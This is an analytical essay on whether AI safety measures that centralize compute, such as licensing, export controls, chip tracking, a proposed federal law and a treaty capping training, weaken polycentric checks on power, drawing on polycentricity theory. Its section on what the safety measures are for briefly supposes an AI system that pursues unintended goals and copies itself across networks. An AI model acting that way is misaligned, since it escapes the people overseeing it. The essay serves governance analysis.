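# Whether AI safety measures that centralize compute weaken polycentric checks on power

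## Computing power as the point where AI can be governed

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialized chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The most capable models need so much of it that whoever controls the chips has a large say in who can build such models. Several AI safety proposals would use this control to reduce the number of builders, through measures ranging from government licenses to a single national or international project. Having fewer builders could affect the institutions that now help restrain them, including regulators, courts, legislatures, competitors and foreign governments. Research on polycentric systems, in which many independent bodies with limited and overlapping powers act under shared rules, gives reasons to expect less protection against error when fewer organizations hold power. It gives similar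 reasons to worry about capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees.

### Training, running and the frontier

Developers train a model by passing a large body of data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, while an algorithm changes the weights until the network performs well. Running the trained model to answer requests is called inference. One copy of the model may need only a few dozen chips, but serving millions of people takes many thousands. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and the rest for inference.

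The frontier is the level of the most capable models of the day, and a frontier developer is an organization that trains models at or near it. Staying at the frontier has become expensive. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which gave the case for governing AI through compute its standard form, reported that the compute behind notable models had doubled about every six months and had grown 350 million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from developers spending more money on more chips, and only a small part came from better chips. Better algorithms make any given level of ability cheaper to reach each year, but they have not made the frontier cheaper, because the leading developers spend the savings on training more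 capable models.

### Four properties that make compute governable

AI developers need compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy once they are public. In the 1970s, the United States government tried to restrict a single encryption algorithm, RSA, and failed. Skilled people are hard to count and have civil liberties. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute differs from these other inputs because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and produced by a concentrated supply chain.

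Frontier training can be detected because it needs tens of thousands of chips, housed in large buildings with heavy cooling and their own power arrangements. By the end of 2025 the data centers serving OpenAI had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. A government can therefore find out who is able to train a frontier model, for instance by requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to report their largest customers. But a satellite image of a data center does not show what its chips are doing, so an inspector still depends on the owner's records or on monitoring inside the building.

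Compute is excludable because chips are physical goods. Two users cannot have the same processing time, and whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else. A government can therefore change who has compute by subsidizing chips for universities or denying them to a rival, as the United States has done to China with export controls since October 2022.

Compute can be measured, so a rule can set a numerical threshold for it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and owners to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at the reporting threshold, working at full speed, would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a training run at the notification threshold.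 At 30 percent of full speed, the utilization that Sastry and colleagues assumed in their cost estimate, it would need about 39 days. They estimated that such a run cost at least $100 million at the time, which kept students, start-ups and university laboratories well below the notification threshold.

The concentrated supply chain matters most for enforcement. Where only one or two companies perform a step required to make every advanced chip, a government needs only those companies' cooperation to cut off a violator. The government could also require changes to the chips themselves, such as a limit on how many can work together, although Sastry and colleagues called such built-in controls highly speculative and unproven.

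Sastry and colleagues gave two reasons to regulate AI development, rather than only harmful uses as governments do with most products. Copies of a finished model run on so little hardware that no regulator could find them all, and thieves may take a model that its developer never released. Some dangers also arise inside the company, before there is any public use to regulate.

Regulating compute works poorly for some other problems. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, less than a thousandth of the executive order's general threshold. Rules strict enough to cover a dangerous model of that size would also cover much harmless science. Training spread over many small sites would be harder to detect, and a country that loses access to chips has a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. The case for compute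 governance is therefore strongest for very large general-purpose models, and it holds only as long as the best models are the ones that take the most compute.

### The warning in the original case

Sastry and colleagues listed the centralization of power among the risks of their own proposal. Greater central authority over compute, they wrote, means greater control over "an increasingly crucial economic and political resource". Companies may try to use state power for their own ends. Officials with such power may entrench existing inequalities, suppress dissent, lose touch with accurate information or make poor economic decisions, risks that the paper drew from the history of centralized government. Sastry and colleagues also warned that an attacker could hijack a switch for disabling chips remotely, and that a central register of who has which chips would be a target for theft. In the worst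 case, a single organization in control of AI could be taken over by an oppressive government.

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a shorter account by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, some of the same researchers, said more bluntly that "some things are better ungoverned". Both texts recommended safeguards, including exempting small-scale computing from the rules, judicial review, whistleblower protection and public reports. The warning rests on analogy because no government had yet run a strict compute regime that anyone could study. It still deserves weight because it came from people who were arguing for compute governance. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which such rules would burden but might also benefit by keeping newcomers out. The shorter account called suspicion on this score healthy.

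They based their warning on the premise that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed". That is true of computing in general, but much less true of the compute that matters here. They estimated that data-center AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, and they conceded in a footnote that the supply of AI chips and large data centers was already extremely concentrated.

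### How concentrated compute already is

The present concentration in AI chip production grew out of the cost and difficulty of making the chips; no government imposed it as a safety measure. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print cutting-edge AI chips, as RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders* (2026) noted. One of its customers, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking is still growing and reached 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 6 percent for Samsung and 5 percent for China's SMIC, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026).

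Chip design is somewhat less concentrated. The American company Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power, and AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei compete for the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). In 2024 Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share at more than 90 percent, but they counted only data-center graphics processors, which excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence that Nvidia's share has fallen by a third.

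Ownership of the finished chips has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together held just over 5 percent, according to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure is too low because it leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap.

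A developer may use chips it doesn't own, which affects who could restrain whom. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed). The last column draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
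|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

Two of the five own almost none of the hardware they depend on. Google rents chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and in 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent an entire data center from another competitor, the company now called SpaceXAI. The five developers therefore do not all control their own compute. A cloud company could stop a frontier developer by withdrawing its chips, without any new law. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues saw no sign that providers were using this position for political ends, but thought they might one day.

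Five is also not a complete count of frontier developers, because the number depends on where one draws the line. Counting only developers whose models are close to the best leaves a handful, while including those a few months behind adds several Chinese companies. Sastry and colleagues spoke in 2024 of tens of organizations. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 in the Stanford chapter, OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, while universities working alone made one. A notable model need not be a frontier model, however, and the chapter judged that frontier systems were becoming concentrated in a small number of organizations.

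Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table probably used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. The compute that the five didn't use went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, freely downloadable models and other uses. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has been growing faster than the world total. If the two companies started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's tripled, their share after *t* years would be 20% × (4/3)*ᵗ*, or about 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and such growth would require an enormous and uncertain flow of investment. Even so, the present spread of compute may not last if governments do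 nothing.

A few companies dominate the supply chain, but authority over it is still divided. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia answer to three different governments, and each company can hold up the chain at its own step. Several parties can therefore block frontier AI, but none of them controls it. A safety measure can leave this arrangement as it is or put one body in charge of the existing bottlenecks. Putting one body in charge would greatly change who holds power, even if the number of companies stayed the same.

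### What the safety measures are for

Advocates of central control over compute worry about three dangers. The first is that people may misuse capable models, for example to design a pathogen or to write computer viruses beyond the skill of most attackers. The second is that developers may lose control of a system that pursues goals they did not intend and copies itself across networks. The third is racing, which makes the other two worse because each developer has a reason to cut testing short if it expects a rival to get ahead. Reducing the number of developers, or giving someone the power to halt them, could ease all three dangers.

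Whether a measure weakens the checks on power is a separate question from whether governments should adopt it. The first question is largely about institutions, and answering it means asking who could stop, punish or replace the people in charge of frontier AI before the measure, and who could do so after it. The fair comparison is with today's concentrated industry, not an open market of many equal developers. Whether to adopt the measure also depends on how likely and severe the dangers are, how much the measure would reduce them, and whether a gentler one would do nearly as much. Two people can agree that a single project would remove most outside restraint on its leaders but disagree about building it, because only one of them expects a catastrophe without it. A measure that leaves every check in place may still not be worth adopting if it does little to reduce the dangers.

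## What makes a system of authority polycentric

Each independent body in a polycentric system is a decision center, meaning that it can decide on its own authority and no other body can overrule it at will. A monocentric system has one center with final authority over a matter, however many offices carry out its decisions. *An Introduction to Polycentricity and Governance* (2019) traces both words to botany, where they distinguished plants with several reproductive cells from plants with only one. Having many bodies does not by itself make a system polycentric, because they may all take orders from one office or have no rules in common.

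### Polanyi's account of science

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi brought the idea into social theory during a dispute over who should direct research. In the 1930s, a British movement that included the physicist J. D. Bernal urged scientists to stop pursuing truth for its own sake and work on practical needs under government direction. Polanyi developed his reply between 1941 and 1951, as Jacobs recounts in *Michael Polanyi and Spontaneous Order, 1941-1951*.

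Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, illustrated coordination without a director with a jigsaw puzzle. People shelling peas at the same table do not coordinate, since each would shell just as many alone. Helpers on a giant jigsaw do much better together, if they all work on one puzzle in sight of one another. Whenever one of them fits a piece, the others look for the next piece that now fits. If a director decided every placement instead, the group would achieve no more than the director could alone. Polanyi called the helpers' way of working mutual adjustment: each takes account of what the others have done so far, and nobody plans the result. Scientists adjust to one another's published results. Buyers and sellers adjust through prices, so he treated the market as a special case of the same principle.

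Scientists also judge one another. Each understands only a small part of science but can assess neighboring fields. These overlapping areas of competence form chains that connect astronomy to medicine and keep standards roughly uniform. Polanyi described the resulting authority as "established between scientists, not above them". A system without a central director can still restrict its members severely. A researcher may have no superior, but many people can reject their papers or deny them grants and posts. Jacobs doubted that this leaves scientists very free, because a few influential people make many of those decisions.

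Polanyi estimated, according to Jacobs, that if one office took over 100,000 independent businesses, the economy's rate of adjustment would fall to 1/100,000 of its former level. That is too pessimistic, because a central office can divide the work among subordinates, as armies and space programs do. Paul Frijters made this point in a discussion under Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), a blog post on Polanyi, and added that social systems do not always adjust for the better. Polanyi himself accepted that central direction is usually the more efficient way to organize a small group. His argument therefore has little force against one director running one laboratory, but more against one office deciding what every laboratory may try.

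### From science to city government

The political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren and the economist Charles Tiebout extended Polanyi's idea to government itself, though they did not cite him. In a typical American metropolitan area, cities, counties, special districts, and state and federal agencies all governed the same people. Reformers called this "organized chaos" and wanted to merge the units into one metropolitan government. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) replied that different public services may work best at different scales. A playground serves a few streets while smog covers a whole region, so no single government is the right size to handle both.

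Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) used "polycentric" for many centers that are formally independent of each other. Whether those centers act independently or as a system is "an empirical question in particular cases", they wrote (quoted in McGinnis 2016, *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*). The centers form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and joint arrangements, or take their conflicts to a central body. Suppose two towns pump water from the same underground basin. If each pumps as much as it likes until the wells fail, the towns are independent centers but not a system. If they meter each other's wells, trade water in dry years and go to court over violations, they form a system while remaining independent.

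One person can also control centers of authority that are formally independent. Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, gave the example of late nineteenth-century political bosses, who organized election campaigns in some American cities and states and expected the winners to follow orders. A boss who controlled every center of government would make a formally polycentric system monocentric without changing its constitution, though no boss ever achieved this for the whole country.

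From the beginning, the idea of polycentricity included a central body for settling conflicts, and Ostrom and colleagues listed recourse to such a body among the signs that a system exists. In a footnote, they also granted that competition and collaboration among local governments can do harm and may then require some central decision-making. Some recent writers use "polycentric" more loosely. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organizations whose AI agents deal with one another, defines polycentric governance as emerging from independent participants "rather than a central governing authority". Under that definition, a strong central court would count against a system being polycentric.

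Eleven years later Ostrom admitted that the 1961 paper had "seriously neglected" the rules under which the centers act. He argued that rules and independent centers depend on each other. A constitution restrains officials only if somebody enforces it against them, and the enforcers are officials too. If they all answer to one ultimate authority, that authority has to enforce the constitution against itself, which binds it no more than a contract with itself would. Enforcement therefore requires several bodies, each with its own powers and able to block the others. Ostrom considered this necessary but not sufficient, since a constitution also depends on contested elections and on citizens willing to disobey unlawful orders.

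Britain is a difficult case for this argument. Ostrom held that party discipline and official secrecy made British governments "virtually immune to public scandals", but the Profumo affair had badly damaged one nine years earlier. Britain has also kept free elections and independent courts even though Parliament is legally supreme. Custom and public opinion can evidently provide some of the restraint that he expected from formal vetoes, though they are harder to rely on in a new institution that has no customs yet.

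### The three conditions

*Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) condensed this history into three conditions: a polycentric system has many decision centers, the centers have limited and autonomous powers, and all of them operate under an overarching set of rules. To see what each condition adds, suppose a chemical plant stands on a river. The town, the state and a city downstream each have an inspector who can order the plant to stop, and a court settles disputes.

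Without multiple centers, only the town's inspector can act against the plant. If the inspector overlooks a leak because the plant is the town's largest employer, nobody else has the power to intervene. A panel of chemists that could only advise the town would not help much. Aligica and Tarko count differing opinions only where some center puts them into practice, so an advisory body is not a decision center, however sound its advice.

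The inspectors lose their autonomy if the governor can cancel any of their orders. All three would still visit, but the plant would need to win over only the governor. The inspectors' powers also need limits. If the downstream city's inspector could dismiss the other two and overrule the court, nobody could correct that inspector's mistakes.

Without shared rules, the inspectors have no agreed limit on pollution and no court. If the town permits a discharge that the city forbids, the plant can obey whichever order suits it, and the city can only threaten. Aligica and Tarko also define the system's members as those bound by the same rules. The rules may come from custom, and the system does not need a single enforcer. But members must find the rules useful, or they will have little reason to follow them.

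Aligica and Tarko listed seven features on which systems that meet these conditions can differ, such as who designs the rules and how newcomers enter. The options for these features combine into 288 possible types. Entry matters most for AI safety measures. Licensing replaces free entry with entry on merit, which Aligica and Tarko placed closer to breakdown, and a system that nobody new can enter has already broken down into a monopoly. AI development would stay open in this sense if any developer could earn a license by meeting published standards, but not if only a closed list of developers were permitted. Aligica and Tarko based their ranking on a comparison of definitions, however, and gave no data on how often licensed fields become closed.

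Scholars disagree about whether the definition should require successful coordination. McGinnis advised that the extent and quality of coordination be determined by observation. Carlisle and Gruby (2019), in *Polycentric Systems of Governance*, require only that the centers take each other into account and have some means of resolving conflicts. This weaker requirement is preferable because, if the definition included good coordination, no evidence could show that polycentric systems coordinate poorly.

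### Delegation, markets and other arrangements

A government that delegates authority can take it back. A regional office may decide thousands of cases without consulting the capital, but the capital can reverse any of those decisions or close the office. Ostrom described the extreme case as a superior who can order one subordinate to destroy another. Delegation may look like real independence for years, until the office and the capital disagree about something important.

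A federal system may or may not be polycentric. McGinnis noted that units nested neatly inside one another, up to a single national source of authority, are fragmented but not fully polycentric. States are decision centers if their powers come from a constitution that the national government cannot amend alone. Separation of powers divides authority within one government. An American bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, who answer to different groups of voters. This division works only while different people control the branches, as the example of the political bosses shows. Polycentricity is broader than separation of powers, since its centers may also include cities, professional bodies and foreign governments.

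Competing companies adjust to one another, and Polanyi based part of his account on markets. But a company can only win customers from a rival, not inspect it, fine it or order it to stop a dangerous experiment, and it depends on courts to enforce property rights and contracts. After critics dismissed the 1961 paper as a market analogy, Ostrom insisted that a polycentric political system "is not a market". An industry may be polycentric in its prices and products while a single body, or none, has authority over its safety, so calling it "polycentric" means little without specifying the matter in question.

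Anarchy has many decision centers and no ruler. Aligica and Tarko count only its peaceful forms as polycentric, because in those forms people follow common rules without a single enforcer. When the rules fail, a polycentric system may turn into violent anarchy, or it may become monocentric if one center takes over.

In a standoff between great powers, each side holds back because it fears the other's response. Fear can restrain a government strongly, but it gives neither side an accepted right to inspect the other, and the restraint disappears when one side stops being afraid. Relations between states can still become polycentric. Ostrom and colleagues thought the concept applied to the regional administration of international affairs, and Aligica and Tarko thought international law seemed to fit it. A treaty with inspections and a tribunal would make relations between two rivals more polycentric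 on the matters it covers.

### Four test cases

Distinguishing two kinds of power makes the definition easier to apply to AI. A right to proceed lets one actor go ahead whatever the others decide, and a right to stop lets one actor block an action whatever the others decide.

Suppose three AI companies buy their chips from one supplier. As long as the chips arrive, no company can stop another from training what it likes. A fourth company would add a developer without giving anyone new authority over the first three. The supplier's position matters more than the number of companies. They form an ordinary market if the law requires the supplier to sell to all three on equal terms. But if the supplier can cut off any of them at will, it has final authority over who trains frontier models, and the industry is monocentric on that matter even with three companies.

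Suppose that a country has one laboratory and five agencies that inspect it, and that the president can dismiss the agency heads and reverse their findings. Five inspections may well find more technical faults than one. But if the president wants a dangerous project to continue, or wants to use the laboratory's models against political opponents, the agencies have no power of their own to prevent it. They are therefore all part of a single decision center. They would be separate centers if their heads had secure terms and a court could uphold their orders against the president.

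The same laboratory could instead have inspectors who answer to different governments, under a treaty that lets each inspector examine its records and order a halt, with a tribunal to hear disputes. The development of AI would then be completely centralized, but its oversight would be polycentric, because someone who won over one government could still be stopped by the others. If the host country can expel the foreign inspectors and keep the laboratory running, however, their powers depend on its permission, and the arrangement is closer to delegation.

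Two rival states, each with its own laboratory, do not form a polycentric system if no common rules limit what either may do and no third body can hear a complaint. Each has a right to proceed and can stop the other only by threats or force. They may still make each other more cautious, or less cautious if they race.

A system is therefore not polycentric just because it has several developers. One laboratory under a working treaty meets the definition better than two laboratories in hostile states. Central rules can be part of a polycentric system, and the treaty inspectors could not work together without them. A worldwide limit on training compute would be compatible with polycentric oversight if several bodies could enforce it and none could change it alone. If one body could set the limit, judge violations and grant itself exemptions, the limit would not restrain that body.

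## Which safety measures centralize compute, and what else they centralize

Safety measures for AI can centralize rules, oversight or development. A measure centralizes rules when one body sets the standards for everyone and other bodies lose the power to set their own. It centralizes oversight when fewer bodies can inspect a developer, punish it or stop it, and it centralizes development when fewer organizations may build frontier models. One of these can be centralized without the others. In aviation, for example, airlines around the world follow safety standards that governments agree on through one United Nations agency, but each government inspects its own airlines, and hundreds of airlines compete.

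The effect of a measure also depends on what it replaces. A federal agency that takes over a job from fifty states replaces fifty overseers with one, but an agency with the same powers adds an overseer if nobody supervised the field before. The location of chips is a poor guide to who has authority over them, since one official might be able to switch off chips in a thousand places, and several governments might share control of a single data center.

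### Reporting above a compute threshold

The mildest measure requires developers to tell a government about any training run above a set number of operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as did President Biden's revoked executive order. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California and New York already require frontier developers to publish test results, a safety framework and an account of each model's capabilities and risks, as Anthropic noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its 2026 proposal for federal law.

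A report gives officials information but no new power to stop anything. If a developer reports that its model can help design a pathogen, officials need some other law to block its release. Reporting also leaves the number of developers unchanged. One state's rule can have effects far outside that state, since developers usually sell the same model everywhere. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expected California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. But California has no authority over New York, which can still require more from developers.

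Reporting rules centralize power when a federal law preempts state laws, meaning it bars states from having their own. A House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July 2026 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

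Broad preemption centralizes rules, and it also centralizes oversight wherever state officials had been enforcing state law. A company that persuaded Congress to keep its duties light would no longer have to persuade the California and New York legislatures. Anthropic argued in its framework that preemption should be "surgical" and cover only the safety functions that the federal law takes on.

### Licenses and mandatory outside testing

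Under a licensing system, a developer may not train or release a frontier model until an agency approves. Mandatory testing is weaker unless the tester can also refuse permission. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized a proposed framework for this weakness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, would evaluate every frontier model before release, but it could not block a model, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The requirement's force would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

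Suppose ten models are waiting and the agency has time to test four. If the agency has a deadline for testing, developers release the other six untested when it passes. If models need a license, the other six have to wait, even if they are harmless. A shortage of testers therefore strengthens developers under a deadline and the agency under a license.

Licensing gives power to whoever runs the licensing agency and whoever can dismiss that person. It centralizes oversight if only that agency can grant approval, and it also centralizes rulemaking if the agency writes the standards it applies. Congress could divide these jobs by having one body write the standards and another issue licenses, with appeals to a court. Private testers would add skill and capacity, but they would be a weak check on an agency that could withdraw their accreditation. Licensing lets every qualified developer stay in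 business at first, though critics say such rules favor incumbents.

### Export controls and chip tracking

Export controls let a government decide which foreign buyers get chips. The United States Department of Commerce can refuse to license a sale, and its rules cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American tools or software. A Chinese developer that once needed only a willing seller now also needs the US government's permission. The controls centralize oversight of the chip trade in one government and concentrate development worldwide by holding back one country's developers, while American developers can buy as many chips as they can afford. The officials who run the controls answer to American voters, but the foreign companies they cut off have little say.

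Bills now before Congress would change who holds this power. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would give the Commerce Department better information by requiring exported AI chips to carry a mechanism that verifies their location. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. Congress could then stop a sale that the president wanted, which would divide authority within the United States even as the controls concentrate it internationally.

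Tracking would centralize more power if it covered domestic chips, or if the mechanism could switch a chip off. An agency can use a location check to learn that a chip has moved from Singapore to Shenzhen. If the agency also had a remote switch, it could stop whatever the chip was doing without the cooperation of the company that owned it.

### Amodei's proposed legislation

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan that combines several of these measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a federal law to slow it down instead.

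Anthropic's CEO would require companies to assess risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents publicly. Independent evaluators or regulators would receive the sensitive details (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). These requirements would set one national rule, but they would also give more people access to information, without giving anyone a new right to stop a model.

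Government agencies, or organizations they license, would carry out mandatory outside tests covering biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. This would centralize oversight more than letting each state choose its own testers. It would centralize oversight less than a single government laboratory would, provided that the licensed testers could publish findings the agencies disliked.

Resident evaluators would work inside each company with what Amodei calls "roughly employee-like access". According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), he modeled them on bank supervisors. Evaluators who can only report are not decision centers, but they are harder to silence if they can take concerns to a regulator, a state attorney general and the public rather than to a single office. The outline does not need to settle whom they can report to, but a bill would.

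The power to block makes the largest change. It would let the government stop a commercial release, an internal deployment or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. No American agency has a general power of this kind over AI models, so the law would create a new power and put it in one place. Amodei would tie it to a defined administrative process to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) doubted that any process could avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He supported the power anyway, because he trusted companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

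Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to improve future frontier models. The rule would apply to every frontier company and close none of them. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated with its own forecasting model that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. The effect is modest and the estimate is very uncertain, but an agency could increase the wait "substantially", and this discretion matters more than the starting number. It would let the agency control the pace of the field even if it had to set one wait for the whole industry, and also influence which company leads if it could set a different wait for each.

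The last element would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. Like most of the plan, it applies to models, not chips. Lifland preferred a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would centralize compute more directly because someone would have to meter how each company uses its own hardware. The part of Amodei's plan that controls chips concerns China. He wants stronger export controls and a block on Chinese access to data centers abroad, and he backs the Chip Security, AI Overwatch and MATCH bills (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

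Two further provisions limit how much the plan would concentrate authority. Federal law would be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so states could set stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied with federal law could still be sued. On paper, the plan therefore adds a federal overseer while leaving nearly all existing ones in place.

Legislation may differ from what an essay proposes. In October 2026, six weeks before Amodei's outline appeared, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company had promised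 to revise it.

### Restrictions that companies impose themselves

A developer can also centralize control over a model without any law. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's ability to hack software, gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar tool. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, confirmed a jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

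The restriction centralized access, because Anthropic alone chose who could use the model and an organization it left out had nowhere to appeal. The number of developers and overseers did not change. The public was probably safer for those two months, but a private company decided whose software got the early protection. Competition limited how long this could last, because other developers were only months behind. A single project would have no competitor to end the restriction.

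By early December 2026, Anthropic had gone further by pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, according to Parekh. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to make later ones more capable, though its staff may use the model for safety and security work during the wait. A company can still use its best model internally while releases are paused, so outsiders may know less about the frontier the longer the pause lasts.

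Other voluntary measures leave control where it is. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company's board can restrain its executives, but a voluntary accord gives no outsider the power to overrule the company.

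### A treaty that caps training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods, has drafted a treaty to prevent that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times the treaty's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations.

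To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. It would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Each H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them running at full speed would pass 10²² operations in about a week and reach the ban in 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years. The limit on clusters therefore makes secretly breaking the ban very slow, but it does little to stop someone from secretly training a model that should have had approval.

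Chip limits alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the cap would match one that takes 27 times as many operations today. The draft treaty therefore restricts research as well. Training runs large enough to need approval could use only techniques on an official list, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to detect forbidden research.

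An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification, maintain the list of permitted techniques and refine the definition of dangerous activities. The draft treats any unauthorized training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a developer could not defend it by claiming a harmless purpose. Countries that did not join would lose access to AI chips and could face sanctions or, ultimately, action to disrupt their projects.

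The treaty would centralize rules to an unusual degree, since two governments would set limits for the whole world. Those two would share oversight, because each would keep its own means of verifying the other's compliance, including satellites and intelligence agencies. Smaller countries would have much less say, and the council could expand without giving them a say. Scher and colleagues deliberately kept it small so that few parties would have to agree to change the rules. The treaty would stop frontier development by removing everyone's right to proceed above the cap, including that of the two governments that run it.

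Scher and colleagues conceded that central chip facilities and lists of researchers could serve an authoritarian government. They replied that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. That comparison is fair if such a system is near and the treaty would prevent it. It doesn't show that two governments should govern the treaty instead of ten, and they suggested safeguards, such as multilateral controls and narrow legal powers, in only a sentence or so each. They also listed a globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for lifting the ban, so a treaty that had only prevented development for years could end by concentrating it.

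### A single national project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. The commission wanted to win a race with China and did not present the program as a safety measure. But a government could use the same structure for safety, with one secure laboratory and no domestic rival to hurry it.

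The commission recommended long-term contracts with leading AI and cloud companies, along with the military's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. Suppliers must fill orders with that rating before any others. If chips were scarce, the rating could leave private developers short of compute, even though the commission did not propose to ban their work.

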